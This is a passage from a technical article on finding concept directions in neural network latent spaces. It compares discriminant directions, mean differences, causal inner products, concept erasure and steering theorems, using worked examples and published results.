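Multiplying the mean difference by the inverse covariance matrix gives more weight to directions with little variance within classes. If $u_i$ are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma_W$ and $s_i$ the variances along them, the discriminant direction is the sum of $u_i\,(u_i^\top\Delta\mu)/s_i$ over $i$. In the example, the mean difference has equal components along $(1, 1)$, where the variance is 1.8, and along $(1, -1)$, where it is 0.2. The correction makes the second component nine times as large as the first. This is right when the variances are known, but a researcher has only estimates of them, and the small ones are the least reliable.

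The standard remedy adds a constant to every variance before inverting:

$$w_\lambda \;\propto\; (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu .$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is the discriminant direction. As $\lambda$ grows, the differences between the variances matter less and less, and in the limit only the mean difference is left. The formula also works when $\Sigma_W$ has no inverse because the examples are too few. In the example, $w_\lambda$ is proportional to $(5, -4/(1+\lambda))$:

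| $\lambda$ | Direction | Separation (standard deviations) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, −4) | 3.33 | 0.991 |
| 0.25 | (5, −3.2) | 3.22 | 0.989 |
| 1 | (5, −2) | 2.77 | 0.975 |
| 4 | (5, −0.8) | 2.28 | 0.947 |
| limit | (5, 0) | 2.00 | 0.921 |

A little regularisation costs almost nothing here. At $\lambda = 0.25$ the separation is still within 4% of the maximum.

What counts as a small $\lambda$ depends on the model. Sadeghi and Becker, who use this family to compare reading with steering, express $\lambda$ as a multiple of the average within-class variance per dimension, which is about 0.01 in their LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model. A $\lambda$ of 1 would outweigh most of the covariance structure in the LLaMA model but hardly affect it in the Gemma model.

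Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work out what goes wrong without the added constant, for probes fitted by least squares to a continuous target. Take the principal directions of the latent vectors, along which the coordinates are uncorrelated. The probe's weight on such a direction $v$ is

$$w_v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance along $v$, $\mathrm{cov}_{vf}$ the covariance with the target $f$, and $n$ the number of examples. Suppose $v$ has no real relation to the target. Its covariance in a finite sample still isn't exactly zero, and typically has a size of about $\sigma_v\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_f$ is the target's standard deviation. Without a penalty, the weight is then about $\sigma_f/(\sigma_v\sqrt{n})$, which grows without limit as the direction gets quieter. With a penalty, the weight goes to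 zero instead.

The formula applies to the discriminant direction too. If A is coded as 0 and B as 1, penalised least squares on these labels gives $(\Sigma_W + \lambda' I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$ up to length, with $\lambda' = \lambda/n$. Without the penalty, the discriminant direction can therefore also put most of its weight on directions along which the classes differ only by chance.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B by predicting the birth years of 8,000 people from latent vectors with 4,096 entries. When they held out a fifth of the examples, the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 on the training examples to 0.38 on the held-out ones, while a penalised probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. They chose the penalty by its effect on the model's output. To measure this effect, they replaced the component of one person's latent vector along the probe direction with another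 person's, and measured how far the model's predicted decade was from the second person's. The mean squared error was 13.7 for the unpenalised direction, the same as with no replacement, and 7.1 for the penalised one.

Accuracy on new data doesn't always expose the problem. In a small transformer trained on an artificial sequence task, the unpenalised probe had less than a tenth of the penalised probe's error on held-out sequences, yet steering with it had almost no effect. The more accurate probe was therefore the worse guide to what the network used. The two tests cover one large model and one small one, and Emneby and colleagues don't claim that a penalty always leads to a direction the network uses. For someone who wants the corrected direction, the tests are still a good reason to keep $\lambda$ above zero.

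### Logistic and support-vector probes

Many researchers end up near the discriminant direction without inverting a covariance matrix. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, fits the weights $w$ and $b$ so that a logistic function of $w^\top z + b$ matches the labels as closely as possible. For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, the true class probabilities have exactly this form. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove that logistic regression then finds $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, up to length, given unlimited data.

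Real probes seldom have enough data for that. With fewer examples than dimensions, some flat boundary usually classifies all the training examples correctly. In that case, shrinking the penalty on a logistic probe moves its direction toward the one with the widest margin between the boundary and the nearest examples. Sadeghi and Becker therefore limit their conclusions to directions computed from the formula, not trained probes.

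A linear support-vector machine directly maximizes the margin and is the established tool for computing concept activation vectors in image classifiers. Its direction depends only on the support vectors, the examples on the margin or violating it. Schmalwasser and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Amnon Shashua that Fisher's discriminant, computed on the support vectors alone, gives the same direction. They also find that in high-dimensional latent spaces a large share of the examples are support vectors, which makes the two methods more similar.

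Schmalwasser and colleagues use this link to argue for the plain mean difference. If the within-class covariance is the same in every direction, the correction changes only the length of the vector, so the mean difference already gives Fisher's direction. In their comparison, it was also faster to compute than the full discriminant and gave higher accuracy. That result is evidence against using the correction with 120 images and perhaps 100,000 dimensions, because so few images determine only a tiny part of the covariance matrix. It is much weaker evidence against the correction where the covariance can be estimated well.

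### Mass-mean probing with covariance

Marks and Tegmark studied how the LLaMA-2 language models represent the truth of simple statements, such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (false). Their mass-mean probe starts from the mean difference $\theta$ between true and false statements and comes in two versions:

$$p(z) = \sigma(\theta^\top z), \qquad p_{\text{iid}}(z) = \sigma(\theta^\top\Sigma^{-1}z).$$

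Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance, computed after subtracting from each statement's vector the mean of its own class. The second version is therefore linear discriminant analysis.

The two versions come from a thought experiment. Suppose the model encodes truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that isn't perpendicular to it. Statements then vary along the second direction whether they are true or false, and this variation affects any score taken along the first. Logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid this effect. Marks and Tegmark consider the tilt an advantage for classifying statements but a flaw when the goal is to find the truth direction. They therefore keep $\theta$ as the candidate truth direction and use $\Sigma^{-1}$ only to tilt the decision boundary.

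They also use the corrected version only for test statements from the dataset on which they fitted the probe, and the plain version for any other dataset. The correction relies on a particular pattern of noise, and statements about cities may not have the same pattern as statements about numbers. In the two-coordinate example, if the correlation of 0.8 vanished in new data, the separation along $(5, -4)$ would fall from 3.33 to 1.56 standard deviations, less than the 2 that the uncorrected direction would still give. If the correlation reversed to −0.8, the separation would fall to 1.17. The case for the discriminant direction is therefore strongest for a detector that runs on the kind of data used to fit it.

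Marks and Tegmark also give the correction a geometric reading. Multiplying every latent vector by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, called whitening, turns the within-class clouds into spheres with variance 1 in every direction. In the whitened space, the corrected score is a projection onto the mean difference. Whitening the example puts the class means 3.33 apart, which is the separation found above. On this reading, it was correct to use the mean difference, but angles and lengths should have been measured in the whitened space instead of the original latent space.

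### The causal inner product

Angles and lengths come from an inner product, a rule that turns two vectors into one number. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) asks which inner product suits a language model. At its last step, a model gives each word $y$ in its vocabulary a probability proportional to $\exp(z^\top\gamma(y))$, where $z$ is the latent vector of the text so far and $\gamma(y)$ is the word's output vector. Multiplying all output vectors by any invertible matrix $A$ and all latent vectors by the inverse of its transpose leaves every probability unchanged. Training depends only on these probabilities, so it does not favour the ordinary inner product over any other.

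Park and colleagues choose an inner product under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without changing the other. Gender is separable from English versus French, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English versus French is not separable from English versus Russian, because a word can't be both French and Russian. An inner product that meets this requirement is called a causal inner product.

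To find one, they assume that if someone draws a word uniformly from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is unrelated to its value on a separable one. This narrows the choice to a family of inner products with one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues have no principle for fixing these numbers and set them all to 1, which gives

$$\langle a, b\rangle_C = a^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,b .$$

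The formula has the same form as the correction in Fisher's discriminant, but it uses $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$, the spread of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary, instead of $\Sigma_W$, the spread of latent vectors within classes.

The correction gives a direction for reading a concept when it is applied to classes of latent vectors, but a direction for steering when it is applied to output vectors. Let $\bar\gamma$ be the average difference between the output vectors of word pairs such as "queen" and "king". The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are the dot product of $z$ with the difference of their output vectors, so the uncorrected $\bar\gamma$ is already the direction for reading gender from $z$. The corrected vector $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma$ is the one to add to $z$ for steering. By construction it is perpendicular to the output directions of separable concepts, so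 adding it shouldn't change those concepts.

Park and colleagues tested the construction on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, each given by word pairs. The pairs shared a common direction for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. Most of the concepts' directions were nearly perpendicular to each other, apart from those in groups with related meanings, such as the verb forms. Adding more and more of the gender vector to the latent vector for "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five, but did not change the preference between "king" and "King".

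"Causal" in this name refers to which properties of the output can change independently. The inner product is based on the covariance of a fixed table of word vectors, not on interventions in the network. The steering results do support a causal claim, but only about the final latent vector, which the model multiplies directly by the output vectors. Park and colleagues say they don't address the latent vectors of intermediate layers, where researchers usually look for concept axes. Whitening a mean difference at an intermediate layer therefore doesn't make it a causal feature.

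Perpendicular directions may also be weaker evidence than they seem. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, reports that the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. If so, a near-zero inner product is poor evidence that two concepts are separable, although *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), a study of languages inside a model, interprets it as evidence of separability.

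Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that the method also limits which concepts can be studied, because it needs pairs of single words and no such pair captures whether a sentence like "The earth is flat" is true. Even a suitable pair can be ambiguous, because "king" and "queen" also differ in their first letter and in their rank in a pack of cards. Nguyen and Leng instead take the differences between latent vectors for contrasting prompts, divide each difference by its length, and average the results. They try both the ordinary length and one based on $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$, so they treat the choice of geometry as an option to test rather than something settled by theory.

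## The case for the plain difference of class means

Computing the mean difference $\Delta\mu$ takes two averages and a subtraction. The method comes from generative image models. Around 2016, researchers subtracted the average latent vector of unsmiling faces from that of smiling faces. Adding the resulting "attribute vector" to the latent vector of a new face made that face smile in the decoded image.

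Supporters of the plain mean difference argue that the discriminant direction $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$ is the wrong one for tasks such as finding out how a concept appears in a latent vector, adding the concept, or removing it. They can still accept that the discriminant direction is better at telling two classes apart.

### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers ran into this problem before neural network researchers did. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) compares a surgeon, who needs to know where in the brain a function is located, with an engineer who builds a brain-computer interface for paralysed patients. Both could train a linear classifier on recordings from many electrodes. The engineer only needs the classifier's output to be right. The surgeon would look for the electrodes with large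 weights and might cut in the wrong place, because an electrode can get a large weight without picking up the function. In one of the paper's examples, two classes differ only in the first of two channels, yet the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first.

Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter from a pattern. A filter $w$ extracts a signal from the data $z$, here a latent vector, as $\hat s = w^\top z$. A pattern $a$ describes how the signal enters the data, $z = a s + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is everything else. If the signal $s$ is the class label, 0 for A and 1 for B, then the pattern is the mean difference $\Delta\mu$, since going from A to B adds $\Delta\mu$ to the average latent vector.

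They also prove that every filter has exactly one matching pattern, provided that the remainder $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with the extracted signal. Up to length, this pattern is the filter multiplied by the covariance matrix of the data, $\Sigma_T w$. For the discriminant direction the multiplication can be done by hand, using the split of the total covariance into its within-class and between-class parts:

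$$\Sigma_T\,\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu = \big(\Sigma_W + \pi_A\pi_B\,\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^\top\big)\,\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu = \big(1 + \pi_A\pi_B\,\Delta\mu^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu\big)\,\Delta\mu .$$

The last bracket is a single positive number, so the result points in the same direction as the mean difference. In the three-coordinate example, with equally common classes, the discriminant direction $(5, -4, 0)$ becomes $(6.8, 0, 0)$. The weight of $-4$ on the second coordinate disappears because it only served to subtract noise.

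This matters when someone adds a direction to a latent vector. Adding the mean difference to A's mean gives B's mean, $(2, 0, 0)$. Moving from A's mean along $(5, -4, 0)$ until the first coordinate has risen by the same amount gives $(2, -1.6, 0)$, a Mahalanobis distance of 2.67 from B's mean. This move also changes the second coordinate, although the two classes don't differ in it.

Haufe and colleagues tested the distinction on simulated recordings with 64 channels in a square grid. The signal appeared in two corners, and a stronger distractor appeared in one of those corners and in a third. Over 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements each, the weights of an unpenalised classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. The two usual kinds of penalty raised this to 0.65 and 0.76. All of these classifiers put large weights on the corner that contained only the distractor. Multiplying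 the weights by the data covariance raised the correlation to between 0.96 and 0.99. The covariance of each channel with the class label, which is proportional to the mean difference, did just as well and required no classifier.

The penalised results are compatible with the fact that a large enough penalty turns the discriminant direction into the mean difference. Haufe and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by cross-validation, and making it large enough to recover the pattern does not improve classification.

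Scalp recordings from a resting person also provided a physical check. A single electrical source in the brain explained each of five patterns with a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.27 to 0.56 for the corresponding filters. The physics of the head guarantees that the contributions of different sources add up linearly at each electrode, but it is only a hypothesis that features add up this way in a neural network's latent vector.

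Even where the hypothesis holds, if two brain processes are correlated, the pattern for one also includes channels that belong to the other. Confounding is the corresponding problem for concept axes, and the filter-and-pattern argument doesn't solve it.

### Pattern-CAV

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, brought the argument to image classifiers. A conventional concept activation vector (CAV) is a filter, because it comes from a classifier that predicts the concept label $t$ from the latent vector. Their Pattern-CAV reverses the regression and predicts each coordinate of the latent vector from the label. With $t = 1$ for images that show the concept (class B) and $t = 0$ for the others (class A), the solution is

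$$h = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(z, t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)} = \frac{\pi_A\pi_B\,\Delta\mu}{\pi_A\pi_B} = \Delta\mu .$$

Pahde and colleagues also point out that filters respond badly to changes of units. If a coordinate's values become 1,000 times larger, the mean difference along it also becomes 1,000 times larger, but an unpenalised logistic classifier's weight on it becomes 1,000 times smaller. In the example, rescaling the first coordinate this way would turn $(5, -4)$ into $(0.005, -4)$. The classifier's scores would stay the same, but its direction would lie almost entirely along the coordinate that doesn't distinguish the classes. Normalising the coordinates first avoids this, but Pahde and colleagues note that people who compute CAVs commonly skip that step.

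To test directions against a known answer, they planted concepts in image collections. They put a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin cancer dataset, and brightened 20% of the X-rays in one class of a bone-age dataset. A third collection was of computer-generated birds. For each test image they computed the latent vector with and without the concept and took the difference as the true direction. On all three datasets, the difference of class means was closer to the true direction than a support-vector machine's direction was, in all 13 convolutional layers of the classifier VGG16. The support-vector machine was better at separating the two sets of images.

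This measure favors the mean difference, because averaging the differences over many pairs of images also gives a difference of means. It is still a sensible measure for anyone who wants to know how the latent vector changes when a concept appears in the image.

Pahde and colleagues then used the directions in TCAV, a standard test of whether a classifier is sensitive to a concept. TCAV computes the dot product of the concept axis and the gradient of a class score with respect to the latent vector. The TCAV score is the share of concept images for which this product is positive, so 0.5 means no consistent influence. Each class of generated birds had one defining part, such as a particular beak, while all other parts were random. A classifier had to use the defining part, so a correct test should give a score far from 0.5. With the mean difference, scores deviated from 0.5 by the maximum possible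 amount for all three networks. Conventional CAVs matched this on ResNet18 but gave smaller deviations on VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0.

The last test was to make a classifier unlearn a planted shortcut by training it further with a penalty on its sensitivity along the concept axis. In the uncorrected VGG16, an attribution method assigned 62% of the relevance to the timestamp. Conventional CAVs lowered this share to 54–60%, and the mean difference lowered it to 26%. On the other two networks, no method lowered it by more than three percentage points. The mean difference raised ResNet18's accuracy on images that all carried the timestamp from 54% to 73%, while the other methods reached at most 60%. However, it also lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%, so the correction removed something the classifier needed.

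Pahde and colleagues still recommend filters for deciding whether a concept is present in a given image. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, more bluntly treats class separability as the wrong target for estimating a concept's direction. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) call the pattern an encoding direction and the filter a decoding direction. They want both for every concept and complain that many researchers use the decoding direction for tasks that need the encoding direction.

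### Cost and stability

The mean difference also takes very little compute. FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, averages the latent vectors of the concept images, subtracts the average over all images, both concept and random, and scales the result to length one. This gives the same direction as the mean difference, because if a share $\pi_r$ of the images are random, the concept mean minus the overall mean equals $\pi_r$ times the difference between the two class means. To classify an image, FastCAV projects its latent vector onto this direction and puts the cut-off at the overall mean.

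Schmalwasser and colleagues equate FastCAV with Fisher's discriminant under three assumptions: both sets of latent vectors are Gaussian, the sets are equally large, and the within-class spread is the same in every direction. The two methods need only the third assumption to give the same direction, and unequal set sizes change only the cut-off. Equal spread in every direction is a strong assumption for a latent space with 100,000 dimensions, and Schmalwasser and colleagues expect it usually fails.

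They therefore tested how well the method works anyway, using eight image networks and 48 visual concepts, most of them textures such as "striped" or "polka-dotted". For each concept, they compared 60 images with 60 random ones, drawing a new random set 30 times, and measured accuracy on held-out images.

FastCAV was 46.4 times as fast as a support-vector machine on average, and up to 63.6 times as fast. In EVA-02-L/14's 1,049,600-dimensional latent space, computing one direction took 6 seconds instead of about 250. This speed matters because a single analysis can involve dozens of concepts, several layers and many random sets. Schmalwasser and colleagues used FastCAV to follow concepts through the training of a ResNet50, computing directions against 100 random sets after every pass through the data. They ranked texture concepts by how early and how reliably each became detectable. "Wave"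 came first in the first block of layers but 32nd in the last.

The speed cost little accuracy. In a smaller run with more methods, the average accuracies were as follows:

| Network | FastCAV | Support-vector machine | Full Fisher analysis | Ridge classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| EVA-G/14 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
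| Inception-v3 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| RegNetY | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| ResNet50 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| ViT-H/14-CLIP | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Full Fisher analysis did worse than the mean difference on seven of the eight networks, which Schmalwasser and colleagues take as evidence that their simplifying assumptions are necessary in practice. However, the ridge classifier in the last column, which is penalised least squares on the class labels, uses the regularised discriminant direction and was slightly more accurate than the mean difference on six of the eight networks. Most of these gaps are small compared with the variation between concepts. The poor Fisher results therefore seem to come from inverting a covariance matrix estimated from 120 images, not from correcting for covariance as such. The ridge classifier took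 about 20 to 56 times as long as FastCAV, but still at most a few seconds per direction.

The two methods also differ widely in some cases, which the averages don't show. In one layer of ViT-B/16, the support-vector machine reached 95% accuracy on a concept for which FastCAV reached 55%, barely better than guessing. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute such cases to class means that lie close together relative to the spread of the classes. The two methods differed by more than 25 percentage points in 2.8% of cases, and FastCAV was more accurate in nearly two thirds of those.

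FastCAV's directions were also more stable. Directions for the same concept, computed with different random sets, had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 to 0.83, compared with 0.22 to 0.45 for the support-vector machine. Part of this gap comes from the experiment's design. The concept images stayed the same in all 30 repetitions, so one of FastCAV's two averages barely changed, while the support-vector machine was retrained each time with a randomized solver. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the directions would change with different concept images.

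A direction should also keep working when the data change. EleutherAI reports that the mean difference is particularly robust to such shifts when used to read concepts from language models, both in its own experiments and in those of Marks and Tegmark, but it has no theoretical explanation for this yet. Unlike the mean difference, a filter relies on the noise correlations in the data used to fit it, which partly explains the result.

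### Removing a concept

An engineer might want to remove a concept, for example to stop a system that screens job applications from using gender. The usual goal is linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor can guess the concept from the edited latent vectors better than a constant guess. *LEACE* (2023) proved that, for a concept with two values, an edit achieves this exactly when it gives the two classes the same mean.

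Ablating a single direction makes the class means equal only if that direction is the mean difference. In the example, the discriminant direction $(5, -4, 0)$ is the best direction for reading the class, but ablating it leaves the class means 1.25 apart along $(4, 5, 0)$, and a new linear probe can reach an AUROC of about 0.75. Ablating the mean difference instead gives the two classes identical distributions, so every probe has an AUROC of 0.5.

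Many edits make the class means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the latent vectors least on average, measured by squared distance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes it with a projection in whitened coordinates that removes at most one direction. For two classes, this formula simplifies to

$$z' = z - \frac{\Delta\mu^\top\Sigma_T^{-1}(z-\mu)}{\Delta\mu^\top\Sigma_T^{-1}\Delta\mu}\;\Delta\mu .$$

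The fraction is a score along $\Sigma_T^{-1}\Delta\mu$, which has the same direction as the discriminant $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$. LEACE thus uses the discriminant direction to estimate how much of the concept a latent vector contains, then subtracts that amount along the mean difference.

In the example, LEACE replaces the first coordinate $z_1$ with $1 + 0.8z_2$. This keeps the part of $z_1$ that is predictable from $z_2$, because that part carries no information about the class. The average squared change is 1.36, compared with 2 for setting $z_1$ to its overall mean, which also makes the class means equal.

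If each example's true label is available during the edit, a variant called Oracle LEACE does better still. With two classes, it shifts every member of a class by the same amount, so that both class means equal the overall mean. The average squared change in the example is then 1, and the edit only adds or subtracts a multiple of the mean difference.

Other methods reach the goal by search. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes one of them, RLACE, as a game in which one player looks for a linear predictor of the concept and the other looks for a projection that makes the predictor fail. The result about class means makes such a search unnecessary when linear guardedness is the only goal.

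Linear guardedness is a limited goal, though. Two classes with the same mean can still have different covariance matrices, which a nonlinear predictor can use to tell them apart. The remaining layers of a network are nonlinear, so they may be able to recover a concept after LEACE has removed it. Even linear scores can remain useful, because the guarantee concerns a predictor's average loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can have an AUROC above 0.5 even when the class means are equal. Suppose every member of A scores 0, while 90% of B's members score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both classes average 0, but a random member of B outranks a random member of A 90% of the time.

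### The worst-case theorem

EleutherAI's post uses the same mathematics to defend the mean difference for steering. Suppose a researcher has statements labeled true or false and wants to change what a language model treats as true. The model's own concept of truth may differ from the labels, for example because the labelers share a misconception. The researcher therefore doesn't know which direction the model reads for truth, and wants a steering direction that works whichever one it is.

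EleutherAI makes two assumptions about the model. The first is that it computes its concept with a linear function, $\eta(z) = \beta^\top z + \alpha$, where $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are unknown. The second is that this function predicts the researcher's labels with a lower average loss than the best constant prediction. The loss can be any convex function of $\eta$ that falls as $\eta$ rises for members of B and rises with $\eta$ for members of A. The usual losses for training classifiers all qualify.

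The theorem states that $\beta^\top\Delta\mu$ must then be positive. The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction. Write $\bar\eta_A$ and $\bar\eta_B$ for the average predictions in the two classes and $\bar\eta$ for the overall average. Since $\beta^\top\Delta\mu = \bar\eta_B - \bar\eta_A$, the opposite assumption means that B's average is no higher than A's, so that $\bar\eta_B \le \bar\eta \le \bar\eta_A$. The rest takes three steps:

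1. Replace every prediction by the average of its class. Because the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality guarantees that the average loss doesn't go up.
2. Replace both class averages by the overall average $\bar\eta$. Predictions for B rise or stay the same, and those for A fall or stay the same. Both changes are in the right direction, so again the loss doesn't go up.
3. All predictions are now the same constant, and no constant has a lower loss than the best one.

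As a chain of inequalities, with $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(\eta(z), k) \;\ge\; \sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal{L}(\bar\eta_k, k) \;\ge\; \sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal{L}(\bar\eta, k) \;\ge\; \min_c \sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal{L}(c, k).$$

The original function therefore had at least as high a loss as the best constant, which contradicts the second assumption. The same argument proves half of the result on erasure. If the class means are equal, $\beta^\top\Delta\mu$ is zero for every $\beta$, so no linear predictor can do better than a constant.

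Adding $a\,\Delta\mu$ to a latent vector changes $\eta$ by $a\,\beta^\top\Delta\mu$. When $a$ is positive, this raises the model's reading of the concept, whichever linear function of this kind the model uses.

A second theorem shows that any $\beta$ with a positive inner product with $\Delta\mu$ does better than a constant after suitable rescaling and shifting. In the example, $\beta = (1, 10, 0)$ weights the second coordinate, where the classes have the same mean, ten times as heavily as the first, and is a poor classifier. Yet its average score is 2 higher for B than for A, so a scaled-down version beats a constant guess.

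In this example, a step of length one along the mean difference raises the score $\beta^\top z$ by 1. A step of the same length along the discriminant direction lowers it by about 5.5, because that direction has a negative weight on the second coordinate. EleutherAI's third theorem shows more generally that if a steering direction has any component perpendicular to $\Delta\mu$, the step moves the score in the wrong direction for some permitted $\beta$. Only the mean difference avoids this for every permitted $\beta$, and in this sense it is the best direction in the worst case.

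The guarantee covers the sign of the effect but not its size. With $\beta = (1, 10, 0)$, a step along $\beta$ would have had ten times the effect of a step along the mean difference. Other permitted choices of $\beta$ are even closer to perpendicular to $\Delta\mu$, so the effect, though always positive, can be arbitrarily small. Adding the whole of $\Delta\mu$ changes $\eta$ by exactly the gap between its average scores for the two classes. If the average of $\eta$ differs only slightly between the researcher's two sets of examples, steering by adding their mean difference will change $\eta$ only slightly.

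The theorem also applies to functions the researcher does not want to change. If the true statements in the dataset are longer on average than the false ones, a function that measures length also predicts the labels, so adding the mean difference raises its output too. This generality protects against badly chosen labels, but it also makes the direction less specific.

Both assumptions about the model can fail. At an intermediate layer, many nonlinear operations separate the latent vector from the output, so a linear function is at best an approximation for small changes to the vector, and its $\beta$ may differ between inputs. The theorem also assumes that the model's output depends on something related to the labels. If the remaining layers don't use whatever distinguishes the two classes, adding the mean difference may not change the output at all.

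## The case for requiring an intervention before calling a direction causal

Class means, covariances and the directions computed from them depend only on the latent vectors $z = g(x)$ and their labels, not on $h$, the layers that turn $z$ into an output. If someone kept $g$ and replaced $h$, every Gaussian, mean difference and discriminant direction would stay the same, even if the new layers used entirely different parts of $z$. One could distinguish the two networks by changing $z$ and observing the output, but not by collecting more data about $z$.

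The main argument of the causal view is that class statistics describe how the network encodes its inputs, and only an experiment on $h$ can show which parts of that encoding affect the output. Training shapes $g$ and $h$ together, so it is reasonable to expect later layers to use much of what earlier layers encode, but they don't always do so. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, cite earlier work in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task didn't require.

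### A readable gender direction in GPT-2

An informal early experiment on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, shows that an accurate probe's direction may have little effect on the model's output. The experimenter trained a linear classifier to distinguish sentences about men from sentences about women, using latent vectors from between layers 23 and 24 of 48. The classifier was right about 95% of the time, but ablating its direction barely changed GPT-2's output.

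After the ablation, a new classifier still reached 90%, so most of the readable information remained and the result doesn't show that GPT-2 ignored gender. RLACE, an adversarial search for a direction to remove, found a different direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the classifier's. Ablating that direction reduced classifiers to about 50%, which is guessing, and GPT-2 then sometimes wrote "she" where "he" was more appropriate. The two groups separate cleanly along the classifier's direction and lie far apart along RLACE's. The discriminant direction and the mean difference can differ in much the same way.

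### Four claims and their tests

The sentence "the model encodes gender along this direction" can mean at least four things:

- A score along the direction predicts gender.
- Changing the latent vector along the direction changes the output.
- The output depends on the direction in ordinary operation, when nobody edits anything.
- Gender alone carries the effect, and nothing else along the direction contributes to it.

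A researcher can show that a score predicts a concept by fitting the direction on some examples and measuring its accuracy on others, but high accuracy doesn't explain why the score works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks compute their outputs, notes that word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe for one may be detecting the other. Even if the probe detects the right property, later layers may not use it.

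Vectors can also affect a model's answer when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects and compute a separate latent vector for each part of the picture. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors at the objects flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the vectors at the objects, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

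Steering tests whether a change along the direction changes the output, which is an easy test to pass. With $h(z) = 5z_1$, a step along $(1, 1)$ raises the output just as a step along $(1, 0)$ does, although the output doesn't depend on the second coordinate. A small step has some effect whenever it isn't perpendicular to the gradient of $h$, and in thousands of dimensions hardly any direction is exactly perpendicular. A steering result therefore needs a comparison with random directions of the same length. Joshi and colleagues regard a successful steering vector as a control handle. It may combine several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, and its effect may come from a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use.

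Ablation gives more direct evidence of how the model normally works. If the output depends on a property, removing that property should make the output worse. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites two requirements for such a test: the ablation must remove the property completely and leave everything else intact. The classifier-based ablation in GPT-2 didn't remove gender completely, so its small effect doesn't show whether the model used gender.

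Elazar and colleagues used two controls in their experiments on BERT, an older language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear classifier for a property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until a new classifier did no better than always giving the most common answer. One control removed the same number of random directions. The other gave the true labels back to the model and retrained the layers that follow. If word-prediction accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the drop.

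A probe could identify a word's part of speech with 92% accuracy. Erasing this information meant removing 264 directions, which lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 62%, while removing 264 random directions lowered it only to 90%. A probe could also tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer. Removing the phrase-boundary information left word-prediction accuracy at 94%, but Joshi and colleagues mistakenly report this minimal effect as the result of removing part-of-speech information.

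Even for phrase boundaries, the result depended on whether the word to be predicted was hidden. When Elazar and colleagues hid it, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases begin and end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points respectively, compared with less than half a point for removing random directions. They also found almost no correlation between how easily a property could be read from the model and how much it mattered to the model's predictions, but this is weak evidence because they tested only six properties.

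An ablation can also miss a direction that the network uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work on language models in which later components, normally inactive on a task, take over when a researcher disables an earlier one. The output then changes little, even though it normally depends on the disabled component.

### Swapping one component between two inputs

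To test whether a concept alone carries the effect, a researcher can take two inputs that differ only in that concept and swap their components along the direction. With a unit vector $u$, input A receives B's component and keeps the rest of its own vector:

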